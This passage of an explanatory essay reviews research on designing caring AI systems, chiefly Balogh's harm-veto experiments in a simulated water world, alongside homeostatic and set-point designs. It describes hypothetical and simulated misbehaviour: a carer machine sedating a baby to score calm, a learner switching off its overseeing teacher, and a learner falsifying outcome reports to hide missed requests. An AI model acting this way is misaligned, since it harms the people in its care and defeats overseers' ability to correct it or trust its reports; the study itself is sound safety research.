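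If the machine calculates empowerment itself, it may not need the person's cooperation to get a high score. Myers and colleagues warn that a machine able to restrict its own observations might raise its reward by doing so. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world. If the machine's model wrongly represents the grandfather as able to manage the stairs, the machine will count everything he could do upstairs towards his empowerment.

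The obvious precautions are to have someone else run the tests, change the tasks, and visit at times the machine cannot predict. Unannounced visits matter most if the machine is also rewarded for keeping the girl quiet, because it could otherwise sedate her between tests and let the drug wear off before each one. With these precautions, gaming a test of ability would probably harm her less than gaming a measure of calm, because the machine has to keep her awake to drill her and she at least learns to stack the cups.

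## Attempts to tie care to the person's condition and to limit it

A machine rewarded for the grandfather's abilities could still neglect his pain. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary lets the machine pursue any reward but limits what it may do to people in the process. The limit depends on what happens to those people, so the machine can't satisfy it by collecting thanks.

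Balogh thinks a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his experiments, a teacher network (the "mother") trains a learner network (the "child") and is then removed.

### Water for thirsty people

The learner works in a small simulated world with a few people in it. At any step somebody may ask for water, and the learner has two steps to bring it. The learner also has its own task that earns reward. A faster version of that task earns one more point but uses up the time left for anyone waiting. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the learner can use a step to replace it. Anyone who gets clean water in time says thank you, which earns the learner 3 points.

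To define good care, Balogh grades each event by how the person's condition changes, not by the thanks. Bringing clean water to a thirsty person scores 1, as does any event that harms nobody. Missing a request scores 0.2, and giving anybody poisoned water scores 0. People write these grades into the program before training starts, and neither network can alter them.

The learner uses the grades to calculate a *measure of acceptability*, a number between 0 and 1 for every action in every situation. The number reflects the worst harm that could follow if events turned out badly and the learner then did its best. When an action affects several people, the number is based on the person who fares worst. A *veto* then rules out every action that scores below 0.5, and the learner takes the remaining action that earns the most reward. If no action reaches 0.5, it must take one of the highest-scoring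 actions.

Suppose somebody is thirsty, two steps remain and the water is poisoned.

| Action | Grade for this step alone | Grade looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do the fast version of the task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Give the person the water | 0 | 0 |

If the learner does its own task first, nobody is harmed at that step, but only one step remains. It can't both replace the water and deliver it in that time, so it must either miss the request or poison someone. A measure that considered one step at a time would allow this. Giving the girl a sedative for her earache is similar, because the first hour looks harmless and the infection does its damage over days. Looking ahead would rule out the sedative only if the machine had a correct model of what an untreated infection does.

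### Why a fine is not enough

Balogh shows that subtracting a penalty from the machine's reward whenever it harms someone fails once the machine's own work earns enough reward. If the penalty is *c* points and serving someone earns 3 in thanks, the machine scores higher by ignoring the request whenever its own task earns more than 3 + *c*. A penalty of 10 fails above 13 points, and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. Shrinking the value of harmful actions fails too. Halving that value still leaves harm worthwhile when a single bonus is just over 36 points, and dividing it by a hundred raises that threshold to 3,391.

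A penalty can work if the engineers know the limits of what the machine could gain. If the value of every action lies between −*M* and *M*, a penalty above 2*M* is always enough. But a company that later raised the household machine's reward for quiet would have to raise the penalty too. The veto needs no adjustment, because the machine's reward only decides between actions the veto has already allowed. In one test, Balogh raised the reward for the learner's own task from 2 to 60 while it was still learning. In all five runs, harm stayed at 0.0118 events per step, the lowest rate possible in that world.

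The veto does not protect the teacher. During training, she ends the learner's turn without reward whenever it proposes something harmful, and does the right thing herself. In a separate simulation, Balogh gave the learner a way to switch her off. He calculated that the learner gains by doing so when the thanks are worth less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task. With thanks worth 3 and the task worth 6, the learner frequently switched her off in every run with this kind of training. For the household, the list of harms would have to include getting rid of a grandmother who asks why the baby is so sleepy.

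### A voice that says all is well

The learner may keep learning from other sources after the teacher has gone. Balogh imagines a voice that gives every action a 1. If the voice has weight *f* in training, the measure's value for missing a request moves towards 0.2(1 − *f*) + *f*, which equals 0.5 when *f* is 0.375. The value for poisoning starts from 0, so the voice needs a weight of 0.5 to bring it to 0.5. Trained networks matched both thresholds to within 0.003. Making poisoning acceptable therefore takes more weight than making neglect acceptable, but a voice with little more than a third of the weight is enough to make the machine leave people thirsty.

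The failure takes time to show. At a weight of 0.35, the veto still held after 1,500 updates. At 0.40, it began to let the learner miss requests after 27 updates. Across the higher weights Balogh tried, noticeable harm appeared 129 to 535 updates after the veto failed, because the learner first had to discover that the newly permitted actions were rewarded. An inspector who watched only the machine's behaviour would have seen nothing wrong in the meantime.

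Freezing the measure so that it stops learning is an obvious precaution, but it preserves the teacher's mistakes. Balogh gave the teacher a rule that was too strict in one place and had a gap in another. A learner with a frozen measure inherited both faults, while one whose measure changed only in response to what happened to people corrected both. When the learner's own reward also influenced the measure, the learner corrected the excessive strictness but exploited the gap in four runs out of five. Ainsworth's less sensitive mothers similarly misread their babies in ways that suited them.

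The influence of such a voice would be hard to measure in a modern language model. Balogh cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one model acquired another's behavioural trait by training on number sequences the other had generated, even though the sequences never referred to the trait. This happened when the two models were built on the same base or already behaved alike. Even if engineers removed from the training data every sentence that excuses neglect, they could still miss this kind of influence.

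### The 486 episodes

Balogh sorts every combination of situation and action into 27 *roles*. One role is doing one's own task while somebody waits, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. The roles leave out people's names. An earlier learner that had learned the names Anna and Béla failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. With the roles, a measure trained in a world of two people worked unchanged in a world of 128.

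Further learning can still blur the distinctions the measure relies on. To test this, Balogh added a second small world in which people wait for a reply and one word harms whoever hears it. He then trained the network to represent harmful and harmless speech more similarly. A protective rule accepted each proposed change to the network only if the network could still separate every permitted action from every forbidden one by a fixed margin. Otherwise, it tried a smaller change or made none.

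Afterwards, three protected networks were each tested on the same 162 starting situations, for a total of 486 episodes. They caused no avoidable harm and completed all 270 speech episodes without the harmful word. In 54 of the water episodes, it was already too late to bring clean water, and the networks left the request unfulfilled instead of poisoning someone. Without the protective rule, one network allowed the harmful word, and the other two ruled out every possible action in some situations, which also leaves people thirsty.

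The number 486 is less impressive than it sounds because no episode lasted longer than two actions, and the protective rule had already checked the network's judgement on every role that could come up. The result confirms that the construction works as designed, but it is little evidence about situations outside the design. A program that calculated the right answer from an exact model of the world made the same choices in every episode. A program that graded only the next step caused avoidable harm from 18 of the 162 starts, always by doing its own task when the water was poisoned and two steps remained.

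Balogh also reports a test that did not pass. He had fixed the criteria in advance, and two were badly chosen, including one that required less harm than was possible in the world. When the five runs were judged afterwards by avoidable harm alone, four had none, but in the fifth the carer kept missing requests it could have met. Its measure had learned only from grades for the next step, and the carer put off replacing the poisoned water. Two of a further fifteen runs got stuck in the same way. This failure is good evidence for looking beyond the next step, because it arose unplanned in training.

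### A learner that can hide its failures

Balogh's experiment most relevant to a machine that might sedate people lets the learner falsify the evidence. A new action, "hide", earns the same reward as the fast task but brings nobody any water. In one version, hiding changes the outcome report to show that all is well, although the person's condition remains visible. In the other, a waiting person disappears from the learner's view one step before the deadline, so the missed request is not recorded.

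A learner whose measure relied on the reports gave hiding a score of 1.00 and chose it at almost every step. Somebody was waiting about half the time. Real harm averaged 0.264 events per step, 22 times the unavoidable rate, while reported harm was zero. In the vanishing version, unobserved missed requests averaged 0.240 per step.

The other learner's measure relied on changes in people's condition. After one example, it scored hiding at 0.2 wherever hiding would deprive someone of water, because Balogh's list of harms counts a request that disappears without relief as missed. The learner never hid in those situations, even though nobody had written a rule against hiding. It could still hide when that hurt nobody, and harm stayed at the unavoidable level.

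Balogh had expected the order of events to matter, so that a learner with settled judgements would resist a temptation it met later. Experience had that effect on the mice that looked after pups before anyone switched on the laser. Here the learner that relied on reports went wrong whichever came first, and the other learner did not go wrong in either order. The comparison somewhat favours the successful learner, which calculated its measure from a table and started with a correct model of the ordinary actions. But a better method of calculation would probably not have saved the one that failed, because the reports it relied on were false.

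If Balogh's rule about vanishing requests applied in the nursery, a sedated girl would count as a missed request, however little sound the microphone picked up. Of these designs, this one addresses sedation most directly. But somebody has to determine whether relief has occurred. In the simulation, relief means that clean water has reached a thirsty person, which the program can check directly. In the nursery, the machine would need evidence that the ear had healed.

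Balogh admits that his design can't cope with a learner that falsifies the relief itself rather than the observation of it. He suggests that the person's thanks would then have to serve as the evidence. That would not help the grandfather, who sincerely thanks the machine after a year on a tranquillizer.

### What the water world takes for granted

Balogh's guarantees hold only if people have listed the harms correctly and the program correctly models what each action can lead to. The roles must also cover every situation, the person's condition must be observable, and nothing may tamper with the veto or the protective rule. If an engineer forgot to list drowsiness as a harm, the machine would reliably allow it. Balogh says one version of his design preserves its table equally well whether or not the table is correct.

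Small additions to the world can break the guarantee. In the original world, two people never wait at once. With clean water and two steps left, the learner can safely do its own task for one step and serve the person on the next. If two people are waiting, one step is not enough to serve both, but the 27 roles don't account for the second person. When Balogh added this possibility, the old measure permitted 8 unsafe combinations of situation and action in a world of two people and 96 in a world of four. A household where a baby and her grandfather can both call for help at once would need a new set of roles.

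The formula also scores each action by the worst single harm ahead, without adding harms up. If one missed request is bound to happen next week, ignoring somebody today scores 0.2, the same as helping, so the veto allows either and the machine chooses by its own reward. This problem doesn't show up in the water world, where an unavoidable harm is never more than a step away. But a baby's teething pain is predictable months ahead, and if it counted as a harm of this grade, the machine would have no reason to attend to a lesser pain today. To prevent this, engineers would have to count harms as well as grade them.

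A machine that hears ordinary speech would also have to work out who needs what. Balogh leaves open whether a large language model can do this reliably enough for his guarantees to apply.

### Linked needs

Another way to limit care is to give the machine a target level to maintain instead of a quantity to maximize. Animals regulate temperature, blood sugar and other quantities this way, which biologists call *homeostasis*. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) built simulated agents that each had an energy level to maintain, and studied when one agent would feed another.

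An agent's *drive* measures how far its energy is from a set-point, and the agent earns reward by reducing this drive. In one of the worlds in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the drive is the square of the distance and the reward is 100 times the reduction. If an agent is 0.3 below its set-point, food that adds 0.1 to its energy cuts the drive from 0.09 to 0.04, and the agent earns 5 points. If the agent is already at its set-point, the same food raises the drive from 0 to 0.01, and the agent loses 1 point.

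In the simplest world, one agent had food and its partner couldn't reach any. Some agents with food could observe whether the partner was hungry, some had a drive that included half of the partner's, some had both, and some had neither. Agents that could only observe the hunger did no better than agents with neither, and hardly ever shared. Agents with linked drives fed their partners, but only those that could also observe the hunger concentrated on feeding the partner when it was hungry. The others handed over food whether or not the partner needed it. The same split between agents that helped and agents that did not appeared in two larger worlds where agents could move about.

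These results support the reply to Hibbard and Loosemore that understanding a person's needs does not make a machine care about them. They also show a mild form of smothering, in which an agent that cares but lacks good information gives too much.

Rewarding a machine for reducing a drive also keeps it from gaining by upsetting the girl and then comforting her, because the points it loses at first are worth at least as much as the points it gains later. However, most learning systems value later points less, so a machine can gain from giving temporary relief. If a point loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, relief that earns 10 points now and wears off 24 steps later loses the machine only 7.9 points at today's value, leaving it 2.1 points ahead.

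The 2025 paper also removes the direct view of the partner's energy. Each agent displays an expression that depends on its energy, learns to read its own expressions and then reads its partner's in the same way. In one world, the best version kept both agents alive for 2,812 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents that read expressions but had no link. This works because every agent has the same expression for the same state, which is not true of a machine and a baby. Even linked agents with an untrained, random way of reading expressions survived for 1,100 to 1,600 steps, so helpful behaviour is weak evidence that a machine has understood the person it helps.

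Linking an agent's needs to its partner's gives it a motive to help, but that motive still depends on a signal. In these worlds, an agent could change its partner's expression only by changing the partner's energy. If a drug could make a hungry partner look well fed, a linked agent that relied on expressions would get as much reward for giving the drug as for giving food.

### Is enough calm safer?

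Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has built a series of test worlds in which a machine can have too much of something it needs. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes one where an agent loses points if its stomach is too empty or too full, so an agent that only maximizes food fails. In another, the agent needs both food and drink, and extra food doesn't make up for thirst. Another adds gold, which the agent can collect without limit, to test whether the agent neglects its body to get more. An earlier paper on conflicting objectives, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), started from loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

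Pihlakas argues that bounded goals give a machine less reason to do anything extreme, and so should weaken Goodhart's law. He also says that agents should not be able to game the scores in his worlds. That may be true, but it depends on the worlds calculating the scores from the actual food and water in the agent's body, and a carer has no such direct access to the state of the girl's body.

In the earlier model of the girl's earache, capping the reward for calm left the sedative with a 12-point lead over treatment. A set-point that also penalizes too much calm does slightly better. Suppose the machine loses a point each day for every point her reading is above or below 9, the reading of a healthy baby. Treatment loses 12 points over the two bad days and nothing afterwards. A sedative that produces a reading of 9.5 loses half a point every day, so treatment wins after 24 days. But the machine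 could reduce the dose until the reading was exactly 9, and then it would lose nothing. Rewarding enough calm is safer than rewarding maximal calm because the machine gains nothing by sedating her more and more deeply, but it can still score better by sedating her than by treating the earache.

With several set-points, the engineers no longer need to get the weights exactly right to keep the girl awake when she is well. Suppose the machine also aims for an alertness of 9, but the engineers have carelessly given alertness a twentieth of the weight of calm. When the machine added up scores, that mistake was enough to make it drug a healthy girl. With set-points, a healthy day meets both targets and has a loss of zero, whereas a drugged day with an alertness of 2 has a loss of at least 0.35 (7 ÷ 20). The machine therefore chooses the healthy day, however small the weight on alertness is. It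 would still sedate her on the two days of illness, and it would ignore anything the engineers had not measured.

Set-points suit food, warmth and sleep better than they suit skills. A machine that aimed for the abilities of a typical five-month-old would treat crawling as an error to correct. For open-ended goals, Pihlakas instead rewards every addition, but each one less than the one before. He is thinking of things like business results, but the girl's abilities would fit that pattern too.

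### The designs and the features of good care

The studies of parents suggested five features that might keep a carer from being satisfied just because a child is quiet. The table uses those features to compare these three designs and rewards based on what a person can do, such as empowerment.

| Feature | Veto on harm (Balogh) | Linked needs (Yoshida and Man) | Several set-points (Pihlakas) | Reward for ability |
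|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a cry as information about a cause | Partly: silence is not enough, but the program already knows the need | Partly: the agent infers hunger, the only need there is | No: the agent senses its own needs directly | No |
| Tolerating distress that serves learning | No | No | Partly: small deviations cost nothing, whether or not they teach anything | Partly, if the machine looks far enough ahead |
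| Withdrawing help as skill grows | No | No: help falls off when the partner is full | No | Only if the reward counts what the person can do unaided |
| Repairing mistakes | Yes, if the measure keeps learning from outcomes | Partly: relief still earns reward after a failed attempt | Partly: the loss continues until the agent corrects the level | Partly |
| Answering to other carers | During training only | No | No | Only if someone else runs the tests |

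Nobody in the first three designs learns to manage alone. In Balogh's world, people can't learn to fetch their own water. If the grandfather could walk to the kitchen but took three steps to do it, a machine that let him would have missed his request. Balogh's learner may finish a step of its own task before it brings clean water, but the person gains nothing from the wait, even though it resembles a parent's short delay.

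Engineers could rewrite the grades as the girl grows, so that leaving her to struggle with a shoe counts as harm at five months but not at three years. But the features that make Balogh's measure hard to corrupt also make it hard to revise. He has not found a single learning rule that both corrects a wrong measure and guarantees that a right one stays right without an outside check. Byrnes faces much the same choice between correcting a machine's sense of what is good and leaving it alone.

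The designs can be combined. A veto could cover a short list of harms that a doctor can verify, such as missed feeds, an untreated infection or a sedative nobody prescribed. Set-points could govern food, warmth and sleep, and the machine's reward could depend on what the girl can do unaided. Nobody has tested this combination, and someone other than the machine would still need to examine the girl, for example by looking in her ear.
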